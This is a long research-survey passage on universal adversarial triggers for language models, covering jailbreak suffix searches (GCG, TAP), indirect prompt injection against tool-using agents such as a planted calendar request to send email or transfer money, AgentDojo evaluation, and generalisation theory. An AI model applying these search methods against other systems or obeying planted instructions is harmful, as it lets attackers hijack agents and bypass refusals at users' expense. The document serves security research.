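# Universal adversarial triggers and how they perform on tasks they were not trained on

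## What a universal trigger is and how overlap with its training tasks is counted

A universal adversarial trigger is a fixed piece of text that an attacker uses to try to make a language model misbehave, whatever its task. Usually, a search program finds the trigger by trying many candidate texts on a small set of example tasks and returning one that works on most of them. The attacker then reuses this text on tasks outside the set. Some triggers look like random characters, while others read like stern office memos. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) traces the idea to work by Wallace and colleagues in 2019.

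Such texts are interesting because they can be reused. An attacker who has to search for a new trigger for every victim must know what each victim is doing. A trigger that works everywhere removes that need, and its existence would suggest that the model's weakness is more general than any single task. How much of a trigger's success on the example tasks carries over to new ones must be measured, and the result depends a good deal on which tasks count as new.

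### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers use triggers for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which differ mainly in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who adds text to a request to get content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the model's input that compete with someone else's. The injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions as user input, against the orders of whoever built the application, and indirect when a third party hides them in material that the model will fetch, such as a web page or an email. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the indirect form.

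Indirect injection matters most for agents, meaning language models that can call tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a payment system. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May. The agent looks up the calendar entry, where somebody has inserted a request to email "Hey, how is it going?" to a stranger. The injection has worked if the agent sends the email, even if it also answers the user's question. An attacker could use the same method to tell an agent to transfer money.

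The agent is vulnerable to this because the model receives everything as one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with markers showing which parts come from the user and which from a tool. *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025) points out that nothing in the architecture separates user text from tool output, so the model has to judge from context which instructions to follow.

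In the calendar example, the legitimate request (who is coming?) is the *user task*. The action that the attacker wants (send the greeting) is the *injection task*, which the planted text states in plain words. One user task and one injection task make a *task pair*, and an attack succeeds or fails on each pair. A *suite* is a group of tasks that share one application and one set of tools. For example, calendar and email tasks would be in one suite and bank transfers in another. The trigger is the text wrapped around the injection task, placed before it, after it, or both. When the attacker wants a different action, only the injection task changes. The same terms apply to jailbreaks, except that the forbidden request takes the place of the injection task and there is no separate user task.

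### From one task to many

Suppose first that the attacker cares about a single task pair. Let $x_{\text{fixed}}$ stand for everything in the model's input that the attacker does not control: the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request. Let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacker's text, $C$ the operation that puts this text in its place (inside the calendar entry, say), and $y^*$ the output that the attacker hopes for. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

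$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} P_\theta\big(y^{*} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

The goal is to find the text that makes the wanted output most probable. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

The target output is usually a proxy for the action the attacker wants. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) targeted only an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting that a model that starts to comply will continue. For agents, Hofer and colleagues targeted a sentence announcing the action ("I will email…") rather than the tool call itself, because the machine-readable call is long and a single wrong bracket makes it invalid. The proxy is loose, since even the nine texts that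 came closest to forcing the announcement in Hofer's single-task runs achieved the attacker's goal in only 44% of tests.

The universal problem keeps one $x_{\text{adv}}$ and adds up over $k$ training tasks, each with its own context and its own wanted output:

$$x_{\text{adv}}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} P_\theta\big(y^{*(i)} \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}}^{(i)}, x_{\text{adv}})\big).$$

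When the trigger is a wrapping, $x_{\text{adv}}$ stands for the wrapping alone, and $C$ also fills in the injection task for pair $i$. In practice, gradient-based searches minimise the sum or average of the *negative logarithms* of these probabilities, which is a slightly different goal. Suppose there are two training tasks, and one trigger gives the wanted outputs probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, while another gives 0.40 and 0.40. The first trigger has the higher sum of probabilities (0.91 against 0.80), but the second has the lower sum of negative logarithms, because a near-certain failure on any task adds a large amount to that sum. An attacker who wants a trigger that works on every task would presumably also choose the second.

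Optimizing the sum fits the trigger's tokens to the $k$ tasks, much as a regression fits its coefficients to a sample. Hofer and colleagues fitted 30 tokens to 18 task pairs. Even with only 1,000 tokens to choose from at each position, there would be $10^{90}$ possible triggers, so some of them may do well on the 18 pairs through features peculiar to those pairs, such as a turn of phrase in one email or the name of one tool. A high score on the training tasks therefore shows that the search worked, but it is little evidence of how the trigger will perform on other tasks.

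Hofer, however, gives a reason why a single trigger could work in many settings. A successful tool call needs details such as the function's name and the format of its arguments. Encoding these in the trigger would tie it to one application, but the agent's input already contains them, because the agent needs them for its legitimate work. The trigger only has to push the model towards the injection task, and the model can assemble the call from its input. This does not establish that a search over a few tasks will find such a trigger rather than a narrower one.

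### Two ways to search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced for jailbreaks, searches over the individual tokens of a fixed-length trigger. It needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, because it uses the gradient of the loss (the negative log-probability of the wanted output). At each step, the program uses this gradient to shortlist the replacement tokens that seem most likely to lower the loss at each position in the trigger. The gradient gives only an estimate, so the program runs the model on a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlist and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss. It repeats this step up to 800 times in the agent experiments. For a universal trigger, it adds up gradients and losses over the training tasks. Zou and colleagues begin with one task and add the next whenever the current trigger succeeds on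 all those so far, whereas Hofer averages over the whole training set. The loss doesn't reward sense or grammar, and the resulting triggers mostly look like gibberish. GCG chooses tokens, but the victim's model receives text, which it may split into different tokens. Hofer's version therefore discards candidates that change when converted to text and back into tokens (about 9% at each step).

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), introduced by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), searches over whole texts written by a second language model. It needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs to the target and see its responses. The attacker model proposes several candidates, the target responds to them, and a third model, the judge, scores the responses. The program then drops the weak candidates and asks the attacker model to improve the rest.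 In the universal version of Hofer and colleagues, the attacker model writes a prefix and a suffix, in readable prose, to go around any injection task. The program tests them on every training task and gives the attacker model the mean score and the share of successes. It keeps at most eight candidates per round for up to five rounds, and stops early once 80% of the training tasks reach a set score. The attacker model also receives a description of the training goals and tools, so the training tasks shape the trigger through both the scores and the model's interpretation of that description. The trigger also reflects the model's prior knowledge of how people and machines respond to instructions.

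### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on agents comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for prompt injection. It simulates four applications, each with its own tools and invented data. Each application forms a suite, and within a suite the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Task pairs | Example: user task / injection task |
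|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments / forward a security code |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague / send someone a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book a cheap, well-rated London hotel / book the dearest hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill / send money to the attacker |

The first version therefore has 629 pairs. Hofer and colleagues report more than 900, presumably from a later release. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) still used the benchmark, running 13 models from six providers on the same four suites.

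An injection can only work if the agent reads it, so each user task in AgentDojo comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. This list helps the experimenter place the injection in an email, file or web page that the agent will open. After the run, a short program inspects the state of the environment to check, for example, whether an email was sent to the right address or money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model for this check because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack that model too.

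This is a stricter test than the one in early jailbreak work. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so even gibberish could count as a success. Scores from a judge model can also overstate an attack's success. In the TAP experiments, AgentDojo's check confirmed only 52% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that the judge rated as successful.

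AgentDojo counts an agent as hijacked only if it carries out the injection task correctly, and these tasks take anywhere from one step to twenty. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fall for an injection and then fail to complete the task. A low attack success rate may therefore mean either that the model resisted or that it wasn't capable enough to finish. The benchmark can also run each injection task as an ordinary user request, which at least shows whether the model can do it.

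### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. *Success@N* is the share of task pairs on which at least one of N independent attempts succeeds. For example, trying four triggers from four separate searches once each on five task pairs makes 20 trials. If all four triggers succeed on the first pair, one succeeds on the second, one on the third, and none on the other two, then six of the 20 trials succeed and the ASR is 30%. Three of the five pairs have at least one success, so Success@4 is 60%. If four of the six successes were on the first pair and two on the second, the ASR would still be 30%, but Success@4 would be 40%.

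Success@N rises with the number of tries, sometimes steeply. If a trigger has a 5% chance on some pair, four tries give a 19% chance of at least one success and 24 tries give 71%. Hofer and colleagues ran four searches for each attack and tested each resulting text six times, which makes 24 trials per pair, so the figure depends heavily on which trials are included. With four separate searches, Success@4 counts a success if any of four triggers works on a given pair. A universal trigger is a single text, so the ASR comes closer to measuring what it can do. The ASR also better reflects the position of a real attacker, who, as Hofer observes, often has one chance to plant the text and cannot refine it after a failure.

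Models sometimes follow a planted instruction even when there is no trigger around it, so neither number alone is enough to show that the trigger worked. The *direct-instruction baseline* is the ASR of the instruction without a trigger, and the trigger's effect is the increase in ASR over that baseline.

### What "universal" can mean

Authors attach the word to at least four claims:

- *Across inputs or user tasks.* The trigger works whatever the user has asked for.
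- *Across injection tasks.* The trigger works whatever the attacker wants done.
- *Across applications.* The trigger works with other tools and other data around it.
- *Across models.* The trigger works on a model for which nobody optimised it.

Johnson and colleagues studied agents that browse the web, and "universal" had a different meaning in each of two experiments. In one, they optimised a trigger over 25 user instructions for a single website and tested it on 200 instructions for the same site. The target was always the same action, such as a click on a particular link, so "universal" meant universal across user tasks. In the other, they optimised a trigger over eight login pages and tested it on eleven others, always with the aim of stealing the login details, so "universal" meant universal across websites. Their formula has a single target output for all contexts, while in the universal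 objective above the target $y^{*(i)}$ changes from task to task. Optimising a trigger for one target does not train it to work across injection tasks, and its success on new user instructions is not evidence that it does.

Jailbreaks don't have separate user and injection tasks, because the forbidden request is both the input and what the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues call a suffix universal when it works across many such requests and transferable when it works on other models. Hofer likewise uses "universal" only for triggers that work across different tasks on one model.

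Generalisation to new tasks concerns user tasks, injection tasks and applications. Success on another model (*cross-model transfer*) is a separate property, but it is some evidence of generalisation. A trigger that exploits an accident in one network's weights should not be expected to work on another, so a trigger that works on both probably exploits something they share. That shared feature may still be limited to related models. Zou and colleagues found that their suffixes transferred best to OpenAI's GPT models, and suspected that this was because Vicuna, one of the models they had optimised on, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Failure to transfer is less informative. The triggers of Johnson and colleagues did well on new instructions but failed on both of the other models they tried, so a trigger can generalise across tasks without transferring to other models.

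### The grid and its five categories

Lay out the tasks of one suite as a grid, with user tasks as rows and injection tasks as columns, so that every cell is a task pair. In the design of Hofer and colleagues, each suite contributes five user tasks and four injection tasks to the test. Three of the user tasks and two of the injection tasks also served to optimise the trigger. Labelling each cell by what the search had already used gives:

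| | Injection task A (trained) | Injection task B (trained) | Injection task C (new) | Injection task D (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User task 1 (trained)** | both | both | user only | user only |
| **User task 2 (trained)** | both | both | user only | user only |
| **User task 3 (trained)** | both | both | user only | user only |
| **User task 4 (new)** | injection only | injection only | neither | neither |
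| **User task 5 (new)** | injection only | injection only | neither | neither |

The four blocks are four of the five *overlap categories*: both tasks seen, only the user task seen, only the injection task seen, and neither seen. The fifth category is the whole grid from a suite not used in the search. Hofer and colleagues trained on Workspace, Banking and Slack and held out Travel. Across the three training suites, the blocks contain 18, 18, 12 and 12 pairs, and Travel adds 20, for a total of 80.

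The "both" block consists exactly of the training pairs, because the search used every combination of the trained tasks. With a sparser training set, a pair could combine two trained tasks that the search had not used together, a milder kind of novelty that the five categories do not capture. The pairs within a block are also not independent. The 12 "neither" pairs come from only six new user tasks and six new injection tasks, so one unusually easy injection task raises the rate on two of the 12 pairs.

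In the "neither" case, the user's request and the attacker's goal are both new, but the tools, their descriptions and the stock of emails or transactions are the same ones used in the search. Only the held-out suite changes these, and it changes them together with the tasks, so a fall in the success rate there isn't enough by itself to identify which change caused it.

Tasks count as *held-out* only if they played no part in searching for the trigger or in choosing which trigger to keep. An attacker who runs four searches and keeps the trigger that does best on the "neither" pairs has used those pairs as training data, though less thoroughly than the pairs used in the searches.

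The blocks also contain different tasks, some of which are easier to attack. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments, the instruction without a trigger succeeded in about a quarter of trials on Slack and almost never on Travel. A trigger that isn't specialized to Slack could therefore still score far lower on Travel, and the gap would look like overfitting.

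## Theory: when a trigger fitted to a few tasks should work on new ones

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule chosen to fit a sample will also do well outside it. Here the trigger is the rule and the training tasks are the sample. The triggers the search could return make up the *hypothesis class*, $H$. If trigger length and vocabulary are fixed, $H$ is finite, so one of the field's simplest theorems applies.

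### Counting the possible triggers

Suppose an experimenter tests a single trigger, chosen before anyone has looked at the tasks, on $n$ tasks drawn independently from a large population. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the trigger's measured ASR differs from its true ASR over that population by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

A search, however, picks from a huge number of triggers using the same $n$ tasks, and the winner may owe its score to luck. To cover every trigger that the search might return, add up the probability over all $|H|$ of them. Setting the total equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for every trigger in $H$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

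$$\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{training}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{true}}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies a one-sided version of this bound to prompts. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length in tokens. For a trigger of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, that is about $10^{134}$, so $\ln|H|$ is about 309. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the 18 training pairs of Hofer and colleagues, the bound is about 2.95. Two success rates cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound gives no information. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would take about 15,650 independent tasks. The 18 pairs are not independent, since they combine only nine user tasks and six injection tasks.

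Testing a trigger takes far fewer tasks than finding one, because only one trigger remains once the search is over. The bound for $m$ independent held-out tasks is then $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. With $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.30 for 20 tasks and 0.10 for 185. Twenty tasks are therefore enough to tell a trigger that works on most new tasks from one that hardly ever works.

The value of 2.95 comes from treating all $10^{134}$ triggers alike, and it does not predict that the trigger will fail. A finer version of the bound gives each trigger $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, chosen without looking at the training tasks, and replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that one should ask which hypotheses are likely in advance instead of counting them. Akinwande and colleagues took their prior from a language model, which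 gives ordinary wording a higher probability. They searched for prompts that would make an image model sort pictures into ten classes, using 20 labelled pictures per class. The uniform bound on the error rate was 1.675, a related bound with the language-model prior was 0.634, and the measured error on new pictures was 0.138.

Plain wording may also reduce overfitting in practice. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimised prompts for detecting hate speech. A search for accuracy alone produced a long, detailed question with an error rate of 8.7% on the training examples and 14.1% on the test examples. A search that also penalised unlikely wording produced a four-word question with a higher training error (13.1%) but a lower test error (11.2%). The difference is small and comes from one dataset, but it fits the theory.

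Such a prior would lower the bound for readable triggers, but not for GCG's gibberish. If readable prose has an average probability of about one in twenty per token, 30 tokens contribute about 90 to the formula instead of 309, and the bound on 18 tasks is still 1.6. An attacker who picks the best of 100 texts, all written before seeing any training task, gets a much lower bound of 0.48. TAP falls between these cases because it tries few texts but uses the training tasks to shape them.

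If a trigger fitted to 18 tasks works on new ones, the reason has to be some structure in the model or in the tasks, because 18 tasks are far too few to guarantee it. Akinwande and colleagues found a sign of such structure in image classification. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on the training images as well as on the test images. There were more than enough possible prompts to memorise the random labels, but the model did not respond to prompts in ways that would have allowed it.

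### When the new tasks come from another distribution

The bounds above assume that the new tasks come from the same population as the training tasks. Moving a trigger from Workspace, Banking and Slack to Travel breaks this assumption, and adding more banking tasks would not fix that. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) derives a bound for classifiers whose training and test data come from different populations. The bound also applies to triggers if we treat each trigger as a classifier that labels tasks as successes or failures, where the correct label is always "success".

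Write $F_S(t)$ for the failure rate of trigger $t$ on the old (source) tasks and $F_T(t)$ for its failure rate on the new (target) tasks. Let $t^*$ be the trigger for which the two rates have the smallest sum, and call that sum $\lambda$. For any pair of triggers, compare the share of old tasks on which their outcomes differ with the share of new tasks on which they differ. $D$ is the largest such discrepancy over all pairs. Then

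$$F_T(t) \le F_S(t) + D + \lambda.$$

On the new tasks, $t$ can fail only where $t^*$ also fails or where their outcomes differ. The share of tasks on which their outcomes differ is at most $D$ higher on the new tasks than on the old, and on the old tasks they can differ only where one of the two fails. Adding these bounds proves the formula. For example, suppose $t$ fails on 20% of the old tasks, $t^*$ fails on 10% of the old tasks and 15% of the new, and $D$ is 0.30. Then $t$ fails on at most 15% + 20% + 10% + 30% = 75% of the new tasks, so its ASR on them is at least 25%.

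Each term corresponds to a way in which a trigger can fail in a new application. If $\lambda$ is large, no single text works well in both the old and new applications. A large $D$ means that the old tasks are a poor guide for choosing between triggers. For example, two triggers might do equally well on every banking task, but one might contain a phrase that makes it fail whenever a hotel-booking tool is present. With $10^{134}$ triggers to compare, some pair like this almost certainly exists, so the worst-case $D$ is probably close to 1 and the bound too loose to give a useful estimate. Trying the trigger on 20 tasks from the new application would be more informative.

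### Universal perturbations in images

Research on image classifiers shows more concretely what structure could make a few examples enough. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's answer when added to almost any photograph. Their program goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the answer for an image, the program adds the smallest adjustment that makes it succeed, then scales or clips the pattern back to the permitted size.

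Such patterns, fitted for six networks using 10,000 training images, changed the answer on 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images. No colour value was altered by more than 10 on a scale of roughly 250. The rates on training images and new images differed by less than two percentage points. Counting the possible patterns does not explain so small a difference. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 values, and if each can shift by any whole number from −10 to 10, the uniform bound for 10,000 images is about 4.8, although two rates can never differ by more than 1.

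Patterns still worked better when computed from more training images. For the GoogLeNet network, a pattern computed from 500 images fooled just over 30% of new images, compared with 79% for one computed from 10,000. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a 2018 survey, reports that around 2,000 images were needed to fool half. Even 30% is remarkable, since 500 images cannot cover all 1,000 classes. But these results also mean that a trigger can do poorly on new tasks because the search had too few examples to find an existing weakness.

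Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A classifier divides the space of all images into regions, one for each answer, and the smallest change to an image that alters the answer moves it straight across the nearest boundary. They computed this change for many images and found that the directions were strongly correlated, with most lying close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random pattern drawn from the 100 leading directions of this subspace fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to find those directions, compared with 10% for a completely random pattern of the same size and 85% for the optimised one. If the same few directions change the answer for most images, a modest sample is enough to find them.

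*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), by the same group, makes this argument more rigorous. If the boundaries are flat near the images and the shortest routes from the images to the boundaries lie near a subspace of $m$ dimensions, there is a pattern with a size of order $\sqrt{m}$ that fools the classifier on most images when either added or subtracted. Random noise needs a size of order $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. For deep networks, $m$ was too large for this result to fully explain the small patterns the group had found. A second theorem takes curvature into account. Where a boundary bends around an image, a shorter step crosses it. If the boundaries bend this way along the same directions for most images, small universal patterns must exist. The deep networks the group examined had such directions.

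These theorems concern small changes in a continuous space, so they do not apply directly to text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (Subhash, Bialas and colleagues, 2023) suggests a geometric explanation for triggers that make a model produce a certain kind of text. The paper conjectures that such a trigger behaves like a point in the region of the model's internal space where the wanted text lies. In GPT-2, a small early model, the few triggers examined did lie close to their target texts. Such a trigger should work on any input but produce only one kind of output, so it would generalise to new user tasks but not to new injection tasks. The evidence is a correlation in one model, and later work has measured activations and attention more directly.

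### Real features or accidents

Shared directions do not explain why a network responds to these patterns at all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial patterns exploit real features of the data, whereas another view attributes them to blind spots that training happened to leave in one set of weights. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a small, deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. People cannot see features that are both useful and non-robust, but training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use them.

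In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues added a small perturbation to each picture in a dataset so that a network would classify it as a randomly chosen target class, then labeled the picture with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be perturbed and labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures. Although the labels look wrong to a human, the new network classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the real classes, because accidents in the first network's weights could not have taught the new network to do this. Ilyas and colleagues concede that other adversarial examples may have other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats these separately as "adversarial bugs" of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes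 a stricter standard, which counts a feature as truly useful only if it also helps models trained by other methods.

Ilyas and colleagues worked with perturbations made for one image at a time. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) studied universal ones in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They fed a network the image alone, the pattern alone and the two together, and compared the scores it gave to all the classes. The scores for the combination closely followed those for the universal pattern and were almost unrelated to those for the image, so the image was in effect background noise. A perturbation made for a single image looked like noise on its own and worked only in combination with that image. Zhang and colleagues then optimised universal patterns on unrelated pictures and did about as well as methods that used the network's original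 training data, which suggests that the patterns don't depend on the particular images used to find them.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations contain less of the real features than image-specific ones do. They repeated the mislabelling experiment on a ten-class dataset. Networks trained on image-specific perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, while those trained on universal ones reached 23.2%, against 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 34.3% even when each perturbation had to work on only 16 images. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks, although when magnified they looked more like their target class, with recognisable bird or cat heads.

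These results can be reconciled because the two groups measure different things. Zhang and colleagues show that a universal pattern is a strong signal for the network under attack, whereas Ilyas and Park each test whether another network can learn anything about the world from it. A pattern can be a strong signal even if another network learns little from it. Part of Park's gap may also be due to variety, since a universal pattern repeats across many images and gives a new network less to learn from. For triggers, working across many tasks is therefore separate from reflecting something that all models have learned. A trigger that exploits a quirk of one model's weights could work on every task that model performs.

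### Three explanations of a trigger's success

There are three possible explanations when a trigger succeeds on most of its training tasks. The trigger may exploit a *shared weakness*, making the model more likely to obey planted text whatever the task. Its success may instead be a *fit to the training tasks*, dependent on their wording, tools or data. Or the *instruction alone* may be responsible, because the model would have followed it without any trigger. These explanations make different predictions about the trigger's gain over the direct-instruction baseline.

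| Explanation | New user task | New injection task | New suite | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Gain persists | Gain persists | Gain persists, unless the weakness depends on the application | Gain persists only if the new model has the same weakness |
| Fit to the training tasks | Gain shrinks if the trigger relies on the old user requests | Gain shrinks if the trigger relies on the old instructions | Little or no gain | Possible gain on the training tasks, little on new ones |
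| Instruction alone | No gain; ASR equals the baseline | No gain; ASR equals the baseline | No gain; ASR rises or falls with the suite's baseline | No gain; ASR equals the new model's baseline |

Real triggers may mix all three, and a trigger may be general in one column and narrow in the next.

ASR alone can't show whether a trigger is fitted to its training tasks or the new tasks are harder to attack. Suppose a trigger scores 70% on its training tasks and 30% in a new suite. If the instruction without the trigger scores 50% and 10%, the trigger adds 20 points in both places, and the new suite is harder to attack. If the instruction alone scores 5% in both, the gain drops from 65 points to 25, which suggests the trigger is fitted to its training tasks. The comparison works best when the baseline is low, since a trigger can add at most 10 points to an instruction that already succeeds 90%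 of the time.

The test in the "new model" column is the weakest evidence that a trigger will work on new tasks. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, point out that if two networks compute the same function, any change to the input affects both equally, even when their internal representations differ. An overfitted trigger that works on a similar model for its old tasks may therefore still be useless on new ones. Real models are only partly alike, so results vary. Gupta and colleagues optimised jailbreak suffixes on pairs of models that accept both text and images, then tried them, without images, on 14 others. The success rates of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same underlying language model.

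## Experiments on new inputs and new harmful requests

The earliest experiments on triggers changed only the input, which was a sentence or paragraph. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short texts that push a language-processing model towards one chosen output on any input from a dataset. The task stayed the same because most of their target models were small networks that could do only one job, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

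Wallace and colleagues' search is a forerunner of GCG. Like GCG, it uses gradients to pick replacement words, but it works through the trigger one position at a time and carries the best few versions forward. For the classifiers and question-answering models, they searched on one part of the data and measured success on another, so those scores are for new inputs.

### Triggers that exploit the dataset

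Three words placed before film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search because it might otherwise have returned ordinary words of praise or criticism.

The effect was even stronger in natural-language inference, where a model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Each trigger was a single word placed in front of the hypothesis in examples from SNLI, a large dataset. On entailment pairs, each of the five best words cut the accuracy of three models from about 90% to below 2%. With one of these words, a negative pronoun, one model labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The model that was not used in the search for triggers lost the most accuracy on average.

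Wallace and colleagues then asked why such words work. Earlier research had found that some words in SNLI's hypotheses go with particular labels, whatever the premise says. Pointwise mutual information measures this association between a word $w$ and a label $y$:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when a word and a label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they occur together more often. The trigger words ranked near the top for the labels they produced. Wallace and colleagues also skipped the search and put three words with a high PMI for contradiction in front of entailment hypotheses. One model's accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%, so counting words in the dataset worked nearly as well as searching with the model's gradients.

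A trigger can therefore be universal over a dataset without revealing a general weakness. The association between word and label holds throughout SNLI, so any model trained on one part of it learns the association and is vulnerable on every test example from another part. The third model was not an independent test either, because it had learned from the same data. A model trained on other data need not have this weakness, and the word is of no use to an attacker who wants a different output. Even within SNLI, the attack worked better on some labels than on others. On contradiction pairs, the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap in every pair.

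Dataset artefacts explained less of the triggers' success in question answering. The models had to pick an answer from a paragraph, to which the attacker added a trigger made of a false answer, such as the name of a city, surrounded by other words. The models chose the false answer for 32% to 48% of new questions, depending on whether the question asked why, who, when or where. The false answer alone succeeded much less often. Wallace and colleagues also built twenty triggers for each question type from words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI), and the best of these did only slightly better than the false answer alone. When they cut each question down to its question word, the original triggers succeeded on 96% to 100% of questions. The models apparently selected text of the type that the question word called for, such as a place for "where", and the trigger supplied it.

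In an early test of a new injection task, Wallace and colleagues replaced the trigger's false answer with another of the same type, left the surrounding words alone, and got success rates of 41% to 49%. The surrounding words therefore captured something about the question type that did not depend on the answer they were optimised for. Some of them were still fitted to the original model. On another model, the success rate of the "why" trigger rose from 49.7% to 72.9% when they removed some of its tokens, although they chose which tokens to remove by querying that same model.

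The last experiment targeted GPT-2, which generates free text. The search for a trigger used thirty racist statements as target outputs and no user inputs. With the trigger, 63% of 100 samples from the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement, as did 58% of samples from a model three times the size. GPT-2 was not trained to refuse requests, so this result is little evidence about models that were.

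These earlier results are only of historical interest for current systems. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) tested a version of the 2019 method on Qwen2-1.5B, a small instruction-following model. They optimised a single four-token trigger for five classification tasks together. With no worked examples in the prompt, the trigger changed accuracy by at most three points on any task, but with four examples it reduced accuracy in paraphrase detection by 41 points. The newer model doesn't fully explain the weak results, because making one trigger work on five tasks is harder than what Wallace and colleagues attempted.

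### Seen and unseen harmful requests

With chat models, researchers tested whether a trigger that overcomes refusals on some harmful requests also does so on others. Zou and colleagues compiled AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests, and optimised one 20-token suffix on 25 of them. They then tested the suffix on those 25 and on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on the requests used for optimisation and 98% on the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had much more safety training, it was 88% and 84%.

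These gaps are small, but 25 requests give only a rough estimate of the seen rate. Twenty-two successes out of 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 96%. AutoPrompt, an older search method that Zou and colleagues ran for comparison, reached only 36% on the seen requests for Llama 2 and 35% on the unseen ones. The similar rates suggest that AutoPrompt scored low because it didn't find a strong suffix, not because its suffix failed to transfer to new requests.

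The same experiments contain another hint of this. When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each request on Llama 2, they succeeded on 56% of requests, well below the 88% and 84% for the single shared suffix. This may be because optimising on several requests at once steers the search away from suffixes that lower the loss on one request without getting the model to comply.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* and got different results. They used the same settings and counted successes the same way, optimising three suffixes per model on their own random sample of AdvBench requests.

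| Experiment | Model | ASR, seen requests | ASR, unseen requests | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix | Vicuna-7B | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| Zou and colleagues, one suffix | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| Meade and colleagues, mean of three | Vicuna-7B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 12.7 points |
| Meade and colleagues, mean of three | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 50.0% | 38.0% | 12.0 points |

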